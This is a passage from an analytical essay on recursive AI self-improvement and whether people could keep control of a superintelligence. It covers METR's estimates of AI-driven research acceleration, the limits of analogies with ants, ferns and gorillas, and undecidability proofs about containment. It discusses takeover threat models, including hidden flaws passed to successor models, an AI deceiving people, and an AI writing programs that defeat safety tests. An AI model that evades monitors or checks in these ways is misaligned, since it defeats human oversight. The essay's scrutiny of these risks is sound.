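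Some measures of capability could even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If engineers measured a system by the average time between its mistakes, the figure would become infinite once it stopped making any, while a graph of its percentage of correct answers would just reach 100%. Ord makes this point about a widely used measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The measure estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but a system that achieved it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

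### What the measurements of 2026 show

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the ratings behind these percentages came from Anthropic's own models. The figures also don't measure how much faster research went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and changed nothing else, the other 74% would have taken as long as before, so research as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

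Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The report's private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. The number mattered because Anthropic had chosen two years of progress in one year as a warning line (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The company planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached that line.

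The pace of AI progress could double without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human staff or computing power. They split the condition $r>1$ into three parts that researchers might be able to measure: how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Growth accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1.

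They estimate the effect of research effort on algorithms at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of algorithms on capability they use 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, $\varepsilon$, so they work out how large it would have to be:

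$$1\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1,\quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon>0.15$$

Each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers no clearly established benefit. Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

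$$4^{1/16}\approx 1.09$$

or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay published in September 2026. He estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9), but those figures assume a fourfold gain, which they consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. At 1.4, each point would add only about 2%, and the feedback would have to be about seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. A modest disagreement about how much AI helps researchers would therefore account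 for the difference between the two estimates.

Both came out before the most detailed evidence so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published in November. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and to scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

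Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. People still directed the research and mostly used the models as assistants. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

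The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how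 much AI was speeding up the work.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even taken at face value, the polls don't show that self-improvement would run away. That would require research effort to rise by 15% for each point a model gains, which means doubling every five points. If the newer model scored more than five points above the older one, the feedback was too weak.

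In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's warning line. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggesting that a simple extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that earlier Anthropic documents put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and then at 1.7. METR's figure is higher still, but partly because METR counted unreleased models, so the figures do not quite form a rising series.

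METR's result makes it much harder to argue that AI contributes little to AI research. It doesn't show that $r$ is above 1, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the period, and the test for self-sustaining growth holds computing power and staff constant. A single doubling of pace could also be part of a growth spurt that soon ends. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion.

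More data of the same kind might not settle the matter either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the result also depends on how the system behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI released another measure in November 2026, a history of how well its models predict text after the main stage of training, and proposed using it to pace development.

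### A threshold for growth and a threshold for control

The threshold for runaway growth, $r=1$, concerns how the pace of capability growth changes over time. If there is a threshold for control, it is a level of capability. Growth can pass either threshold without passing the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that people lose control when capability reaches 100 times its starting level. The three systems from the earlier example would reach that level at very different times. The lower row of this table assumes that people also get better at control, so the level at which they lose it starts at 100 and doubles every two years.

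| Limit of control | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Doubles every two years | never | 7.0 years | 1.9 years |

If the limit stays fixed, all three systems pass it, even the one whose growth keeps slowing. So people could lose control even if self-improvement doesn't run away. But slow growth gives them time to improve their methods, and in this example that keeps them ahead of the slowest system permanently. Against the fastest, the same effort gains them about three weeks.

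Levelling off helps with control only if it happens early enough. Suppose people could control a system until the capability gap reached 100. A system that improved explosively but levelled off at 50 would stay below that limit, while one that levelled off at 1,000 would pass it long before slowing down. Nobody knows where the limit is, or whether a single number could express it, since control may not depend on the capability gap alone. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

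Fast progress can also cause trouble at levels of capability that people could manage if they had more time. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would bring a decade of progress, and governments and safety teams would have a tenth of the time they would otherwise have had. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a range of two to 20 times from interviews with AI researchers.

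The simplest effect of faster self-improvement is that it leaves less time to test each model. Suppose a thorough safety check of a new model takes six weeks. If a round of self-improvement takes three months, people finish the check when the next model is about half built. If a round takes one month, by the time they finish, the model they are checking has built its successor, and that successor is building another. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successors before anyone found it.

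But a company could refuse to let a model work on its successor until it had passed the check. Each round would then take at least six weeks, and by Ord's theorem capability could not go to infinity in finite time. A runaway in the strict mathematical sense could therefore begin only after people had abandoned the fixed-length check or lost the power to enforce it, so it could not be what first took control away from them.

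The remaining growth could still be dangerous. If each six-week round doubled capability, a year would multiply it about 400 times, and a check protects people only if it detects what is wrong. Insisting on the check would also mean giving up more progress as research sped up. At today's pace, a six-week delay sets a company back by six weeks of progress, but if AI made research ten times faster, a rival that skipped the check would gain more than a year of progress at today's pace.

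## Whether the comparison with plants and insects holds

Step 2 of the escape-velocity argument also includes the claim that self-improvement, whatever its pace, would eventually leave people as far behind machines as plants or insects are behind people.

People act faster than ferns and ants, understand more, can explain things to one another, and can dig up the ferns or poison the ants. A machine could be far ahead of people in one of these ways without being ahead in the others. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone.

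### Ten thousand times faster

The comparison gives a number only for the difference in speed. In an extract from *Novacene* reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene* (2019), Lovelock estimates that AI is about 10,000 times faster than people in thought and action, and that people are about 10,000 times faster than plants. If he is right, one human second would feel to the machine like 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, and one human day would feel like 27 years.

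Other writers use very different speed ratios. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who is 50 times slower than his company, and elsewhere imagines superintelligent systems running "hundreds of times faster" than people. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers.

| Ratio | One human second feels like | One human day feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 seconds | 50 days |
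| 300 | 5 minutes | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2,700 years |

Lovelock's figure is a rough guess. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he says that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire. But the fastest human nerves carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and copper wire at roughly 200 million, a ratio of about two million. The book extract comes closer, giving a million as the theoretical gain and 10,000 as the practical one, but it doesn't explain the reduction. Lovelock also seems to have mixed up the two figures. He writes that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to a cyborg, which is about right for a day's journey at a million to one. At 10,000 to one, it would feel like 27 years.

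His two ratios of 10,000 also measure slightly different things. Plants seem slow to people mainly because they move slowly. A seedling takes hours to bend towards a window, and a person can turn round in a second. But Lovelock says cyborgs would be "able to move no faster than us", because the same physical limits apply to them. A gardener can pull up a weed before it responds, whereas people would still see a robot approaching across a room, even if the very fast mind controlling it had spent what felt like years planning the move.

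Thinking faster doesn't by itself speed up experiments, building or shipping. Suppose a project needs ten years of thought followed by two years of experiments and construction. At Lovelock's ratio of 10,000 to one, the thinking takes about nine hours, so the whole project takes just over two years instead of twelve, which is about six times faster. A fast thinker could also plan better experiments and run more of them at once, but concrete would still have to set and crops would still have to grow. Writing software or breaking into a computer network would speed up much more, because nearly all of the work happens inside computers.

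*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* includes an argument that speed alone would be enough for the comparison to hold, because human brains are "glacially slow". On this argument, there could be an AI civilisation a million years old within one to four years of the first AI able to do open-ended research. But that civilisation would have at most four years of experimental results to go with its million years of thought. It might get very far in mathematics, but its progress in biology would be limited by the time cells take to divide.

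Language models already reach the ratio of 10,000 on some tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that today's models can take in several books in seconds. If a person needs 18 hours to read three books and a model needs six seconds, the model reads about 10,000 times faster. This hasn't put people in the position of plants, because they can still decide what the model reads and ignore its conclusions. Like the slow chief executive, they could also require some decisions to wait for them, though that wouldn't help with decisions they couldn't understand.

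### The fern's one question a week

Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly created AI that loyally wants to carry out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. The AI will have to make many decisions by itself, and Aguirre concludes that the fern has no meaningful control over them, however good the AI's intentions are.

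The fern has two handicaps, and only one of them is serious. At Lovelock's ratio, a week between questions would feel like about 190 years. But a weekly answer can still settle a lot. Each yes or no can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so a year of well-chosen questions could pick out one plan from

$$2^{52} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{15}$$

Voters have some control over their governments even though they answer only one question every few years. An AI could likewise ask a person which broad direction to take and work out the details itself. It couldn't do this with a fern, however often it asked, because ferns don't understand questions.

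So the example depends almost entirely on the gap in understanding, which it assumes without giving evidence. It also requires a fern with some human abilities, since real ferns don't write detailed notes or create their servants.

### Aligning people with ants

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, treats the gap in understanding much more carefully in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had somehow been able to choose people's aims. He assumes that the people are willing and that the method works, which sets aside most of what alignment researchers worry about. The ants still have to decide what to ask for, using only the concepts that ants have.

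Conitzer tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. In the first, people do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study anything else, so when a disease destroys the colonies they have no idea what to do. In the second, people are allowed to act more freely, but they get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals right beside the colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them afterwards what an anteater farm is.

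The ants might try tighter limits. In one memoir, people are allowed to study disease but not to change what they do for the ants, so they identify the fungus responsible and let it spread. People who are allowed only to give information can tell the ants where food is, but not what an infection is. Others are allowed to act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

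The last two memoirs give people more freedom. In one, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. People fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep the hill safe, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as people do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be very different from actual ants.

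He concludes that a superintelligence would have options that people had never imagined and that human concepts fit badly. Instructions written in those concepts would either rule out most of the good it could do or permit things that people would hate if they understood them. This is a problem for step 3 even if the superintelligence is obedient.

But most of the memoirs describe missed opportunities rather than disasters. The fungus would have killed the ants even if people had never existed. Only the anteater farms leave the ants clearly worse off, and they appear in the one memoir where people pursue a badly chosen reward with no limit on their methods. Conitzer allows that people might settle for less than everything the universe has to offer. If so, an AI that took only actions people recognised could be safe and still useful, provided competition didn't push its owners to remove that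 limit.

The argument also applies only if the gap is as wide as the one between people and ants, which Conitzer doesn't claim to show. He considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go", so that AI would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, given enough time and help. He sees little reason to think that the limit of intelligence is so close to the human level, given how recently humans appeared. *From AGI to ASI* also describes a plateau near human intelligence as unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together, though it predicts that limits on computing power will eventually matter.

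Conitzer is more sympathetic to the idea that language and culture let people keep learning things that were once beyond them. Schoolchildren now have the concept of a virus, which nobody had in 1700 and no ant will ever acquire. But he doubts whether this learning can go on for ever with unaided human brains. His example is quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. That example could support either side, because people evidently don't need a good intuitive grasp of something to use it. Physicists disagree about what the theory means, but they can test its predictions very precisely, and engineers use it to design lasers.

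Conitzer also suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy. For example, if there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel safer leaving decisions to it. But they might dislike what it discovered, such as a duty to let humanity gradually die out. Conitzer doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. The term comes from computer science, where researchers who can't solve a hard class of problems exactly often find methods that work reasonably well.

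### Checking an answer without finding it

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. For example, most people would have to try one divisor after another to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but they can check that 83 and 97 are right with one multiplication. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still check the answer in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find it. A weaker mind can therefore hold a stronger one to account on some questions.

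*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) discusses a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. People could easily check that AlphaGo had won, but they couldn't follow how it had done so. The paper argues that the reasons behind a sufficiently powerful system's choices become physically inaccessible to people, because no chain of steps short enough for a human mind would capture them. This may be true of some strategies, but Move 37 is a weak example, since professional players have studied games by such programs and adopted some of their ideas.

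Go is also an unusually easy case, since the game, like Carlsen's chess, soon shows who was right. There is no similar check on whether a new constitution will still be working well in a century. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) accepts that people wouldn't be a superintelligence's intellectual equals, and doubts that rules written by weaker minds would constrain it permanently. But it argues that a society with skilled mathematicians would be better placed than one without them, because they could recognise an incomplete proof or notice that a correct proof answers the wrong question. The paper's main concern is that institutions will come to rely on machines so heavily that they lose this ability, which ants never had.

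### Why people don't trade with ants

Lovelock found negotiation between people and cyborgs almost impossible to imagine. A common version of this idea is that people don't trade with ants, so a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people. Katja Grace (2023), who works on AI risk at the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is wrong about why people don't trade with ants.

Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she sets the colony's wage at $5 a day to make the work attractive. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and a colony that took three weeks over a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot would move about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor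 of a small cafeteria. Both sides could gain from the trade, and people can't get most of these services by force.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain. An AI could explain its offer to people in plain English. Grace thinks useful bargains need very few shared concepts, so people could still trade with an AI that might have many ideas they could never grasp. Being able to tell ants "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough to improve relations with them. A difference in speed needn't prevent bargaining either, since merchants once traded by letters that took months to arrive.

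This is a good reply to the claim that a wide gap makes trade impossible, but it doesn't show that trade would last. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point, whereas ants can still do things that people can't. She wonders whether an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people. The stronger side would also need a reason to keep its word, and she says little about what that would be.

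Communication also creates a risk, because a superintelligence that can offer people a trade can also deceive them. People can't persuade an ant to do something, because ants don't understand language. Vinge's prisoner relied on the same ability to communicate that makes trade possible.

### Intelligence and power

Most writers use apes rather than insects to illustrate how intelligence relates to power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could stay in charge alongside much more intelligent machines. Bostrom asks why chimpanzees haven't switched humanity off, and answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence would. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues more generally that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that the earlier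 inhabitants can't undo the changes. Mountain gorillas fit this description. Only about a thousand are left, and they depend on people who choose to protect them.

The pattern is much weaker among other animals. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, but as AI Impacts notes, it isn't clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. Human power may come less from individual brains than from the ability to store knowledge and pass it on, since a person who grew up alone in a forest would be no great threat to a gorilla. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly holds that no other species has done so much to go beyond what an individual can do.

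This weakens the comparison, because people facing a superintelligence would have governments, armies and libraries, which gorillas never had. But machines could have the same advantage. Copies of one AI model could share whatever any of them learned, much faster than people can teach one another. Even if organisation explains human power better than intelligence does, a superintelligence that was also better organised than people would still be dangerous.

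Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to divide intelligence into capability and power. A system may be able to design a better electricity grid without having permission to run one. This distinction didn't protect gorillas, because early humans didn't need their permission to make tools or clear land. An AI would at first need people to supply its chips, electricity and access to other computers. People could have some control over the AI, but only while it depended on them.

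AI Impacts also gives a human comparison, noting that powerful countries rarely wipe out weaker ones today and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is only modest comfort, because colonised people were as intelligent as the people who ruled them and could learn to use their rulers' weapons, laws and political ideas. Some populations also came close to disappearing long before independence.

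Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence has proved its worth. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions haven't especially favoured clever animals. Klotz adds that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that uses it. But he compares a whole group of related species with a single one, which exaggerates the difference. He also grants that humans dominate their environment, which matters more for control than how long a species lasts. Companies catch horseshoe crabs and take their blood to test medicines for contamination, and the crabs' long history doesn't help them prevent this.

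However, people haven't mastered every insect or plant. Mosquitoes, cockroaches and bindweed have all survived determined efforts to get rid of them, far more because they are small, numerous and hard to find than because of human goodwill. They also breed so quickly that the few individuals able to survive a poison soon replace the rest. People leave many other insects alone because killing them all would cost more than it was worth, or because crops need them.

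Very little of this would protect people from a superintelligence. Humans are large, need a lot of food, and take decades to replace a generation. In these respects they are more like gorillas than mosquitoes. Fast breeding doesn't always save insects either. American scientists eliminated the screwworm fly from the United States in the twentieth century by releasing huge numbers of sterilised males, so that females mated without producing young. The flies kept behaving normally while the plan worked, much as Conitzer fears people might.

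### When the weaker side steers

Some creatures do seem to control a mind far ahead of their own, which step 3 rules out. Pets are the most familiar example. They get food, shelter and medical care from people, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* describes how well dogs read human gestures and body language. Like Hinton's baby, a dog can get a person out of bed. But its owners decide where it lives, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. People have also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to suit themselves, and some breeds now struggle to breathe. A superintelligence that kept people as pets might likewise change them to suit itself.

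Parasites are a better counterexample, because some make their hosts act against the hosts' own interests. Scientific American's *You Know Those Parasites That Control Our Brains?* describes one that needs to get from an ant into a grazing mammal. It makes the ant climb a plant and cling there until an animal eats both. If the day gets hot enough to endanger the ant, the parasite releases it, then takes over again when the temperature falls. Protozoa are single-celled and have no brains, but Scientific American's *Protozoa Could Be Controlling Your Brain* reports that some infect their host's brain and can even drive the host to its death.

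These cases refute the claim that control always belongs to the greater mind. They give less reason to think that people could copy them. A parasite controls one or two behaviours rather than its host's whole life, and its method evolved over vast numbers of generations in which most variants failed. Hosts also adapt. Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, considers how pressure from parasites may have shaped the evolution of brains. A superintelligence could look for a hidden control and remove it much faster than hosts can evolve defences.

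Developers do have one of the parasite's advantages, access to the inside. They can read and change the numbers that make up an AI model, but they understand only part of what those numbers do. This access is most useful before the system can defend itself.

In a talk for Big Think, the mathematician and podcast host Eric Weinstein draws a different lesson from a similar example, the mirror orchid, which fools insects into pollinating it without making nectar. He worries that fairly dumb AI could exploit people in the same way. Being more intelligent than a machine therefore wouldn't guarantee that people could control it.

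People often direct others who are more expert than they are. Patients hire surgeons, and shareholders employ managers who know far more about the company. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* adds that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. But surgeons work under laws, and a patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon, so much of the control comes from other experts of similar ability.

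The same page quotes a case from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which this help is missing. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it for him. Interviews, trial periods and references don't help much, because a dishonest applicant can do well in all of them. An adult he trusted could help him check the applicants. To check a superintelligence, people would probably need another AI in that role, and some reason to believe it was on their side. Researchers have started to test how well weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems, with mixed results so far.

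Large organisations offer another comparison. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats them as a kind of human superintelligence because they have far more power than any individual. Law restrains them, but they also help to shape it, and the paper predicts the same for artificial superintelligence. People have kept some control over companies partly because companies consist of people, who can report crimes, go on strike or go to prison. A company staffed entirely by AI would have none of these checks unless somebody designed them in.

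Gorillas, ants and ferns didn't choose what people would be like or whether people would exist, but people can influence both for a superintelligence. This difference doesn't make a superintelligence less capable once it exists, so it offers little comfort to people who have already built one carelessly. It matters most beforehand, while people can still test smaller systems, decide what to connect them to, and refuse to go further.

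## Whether uncontrollability can be proved

Comparisons with insects and gorillas don't prove that people would lose control of a superintelligence, though they can make it seem likely. Some computer scientists claim to have a mathematical proof that a superintelligence can't be controlled. If they are right, step 3 of the escape-velocity argument is a theorem, and no safety research will overturn it.

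### The halting problem

The best-known of these proofs starts from a discovery that Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Some programs finish, such as one that counts from 1 to 100. Others run for ever, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number. It would be useful to have a checker that could take any program and its input and determine whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

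Turing showed that nobody can write such a checker. If one existed, a programmer could write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the result is that the program would stop, Contrary runs for ever. Otherwise, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's prediction, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

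A yes-or-no problem is "undecidable" if no single procedure finishes with the right answer in every case. Turing's result does not rule out a procedure that is right about nearly all programs, or one that sometimes answers "don't know".

People can also settle individual cases of an undecidable problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* gives the example of "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of the same size that stop. No procedure can identify them at every size. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unclassified. Mathematicians classified the last of these in 2024 and confirmed that the record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps. The problem is far harder with six states, where one program known in 2010 runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

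### From halting to harm

The computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues wrote *Superintelligence cannot be contained* in 2016, and a journal published it in 2021. They assume for the sake of argument that programmers can define harm precisely. A containment system then has to predict whether a program will harm people, block it if so, and otherwise let it run.

Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always make this prediction correctly, for every program and every input. Take any computation $T$ with input $I$, and build a program called HaltHarm that has two instructions:

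1. Run $T$ on $I$, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The first instruction can't hurt anyone, and the program reaches the second only if the first finishes. Therefore

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

Anyone with the Harm procedure could use it to find out whether any given computation halts, without running HaltHarm. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every computation, so the Harm procedure cannot exist.

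The proof is sound, but people have taken it to show more than it does. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much broader claim, and quoted Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's six authors, as calling the containment algorithm "unusable".

### What the proof covers

Under the theorem, no single procedure can judge all programs correctly, but this doesn't imply that there is a program nobody can judge. Rice's theorem, a more general result cited in the same paper, implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. Programmers still write password checkers that work, because they only have to understand the one they are writing.

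The proof doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. HaltHarm has only two instructions. If we replace "harm people" with "delete the files", the same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will delete files. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the problem is this general. They write that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine might be able to do, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

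This makes the theorem weak support for step 3, the claim that control fails because the capability gap is too wide. The theorem would hold even if there were no gap. It also applies to the superintelligence, which couldn't predict what every program will do either.

To connect the theorem to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could simulate any computer and could harm people. It concludes that nobody can tell for every input whether the machine will do harm. That would be true of a machine that carried out any instructions it received, including an instruction to finish by hurting someone. But the paper's assumptions cover only what the machine can do, and they don't establish that it would follow such an instruction. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal computer. Such a man could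 work through any calculation and still refuse if the last line told him to hit somebody. If a machine always refused to harm people, a very simple procedure that predicted "no harm" for every input would always be right.

Even Yampolskiy, who believes that control is impossible, says in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), to clarify that the argument leaves room for practical work on the safety of future systems. The 2016 abstract of the original paper called "such containment" impossible in principle, and the slightly more careful abstract of the journal version says this of "total containment".

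### A checker that may refuse

The checker that is impossible to build would have to approve every safe program and block every dangerous one. A checker that may refuse safe programs is much easier to build. At the extreme, it could refuse every program, which would be safe but useless.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what lies between these extremes. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run and must never admit one that would open a certain safe. One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two prime numbers, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since it was posed in 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. The gatekeeper doesn't have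 to know whether it is, because it can reject the program and wait for one that is easier to understand.

Let $P$ be the set of all safe programs and $O$ the programs that people really need to run. The gatekeeper needs a set $A$ of programs to admit such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

It must be able to check whether a program belongs to $A$, but it doesn't need to recognise every program in $P$. Undecidability prevents it from making $A$ equal to $P$, but that matters only if people need every safe program.

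Engineers already use gatekeepers of this kind. The eBPF verifier lets a small program run inside the core of an operating system only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check it.

Any check that never certifies a dangerous program will leave some safe programs uncertified. For any such check, a programmer can write a program that takes the forbidden action if the check certifies it and otherwise does nothing. The check can't certify this program without being wrong, so the program does nothing and is safe, but remains uncertified. Losing that program matters little, but crude checks also exclude more useful ones. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest check, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, on every possible program of a very simple kind. It never admitted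 a dangerous program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three internal states to five.

Testing is a weaker alternative to proof. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the longest programs for eight steps missed about 30% of the unsafe ones among them, and watching for 128 steps missed none. The Goldbach program passed a test of a million steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". This isn't very comforting, because a superintelligence that wanted to get something past a test could write the kind of program that defeats it. A gatekeeper that insisted on proof would refuse such a program.

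People can also prevent an action without predicting it. For example, a monitor can let a program run and block any instruction to open a safe if the program issues one.

These methods all need a precise description of the forbidden action, and harm to people is much harder to describe than opening a safe, particularly if it comes through a conversation, a share price or a new organism. Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification for a related reason. They argue that it works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, and much more relevant to superintelligence than the theorem, but it isn't a proof, because someone might find a useful system that fits within the limits.

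### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no general method can decide whether any given AI model is aligned. But they argue that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned AIs by combining operations from a finite set already proven to be aligned. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Alignment would then be part of the design rather than something developers try to add to a finished model. The argument shows that such systems exist, but not that any of them would be as capable as the models companies train now.

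Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a guarantee of this kind covers one fixed system at one moment, while a system capable of recursive self-improvement will become a different system. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, and that such a system is no longer general.

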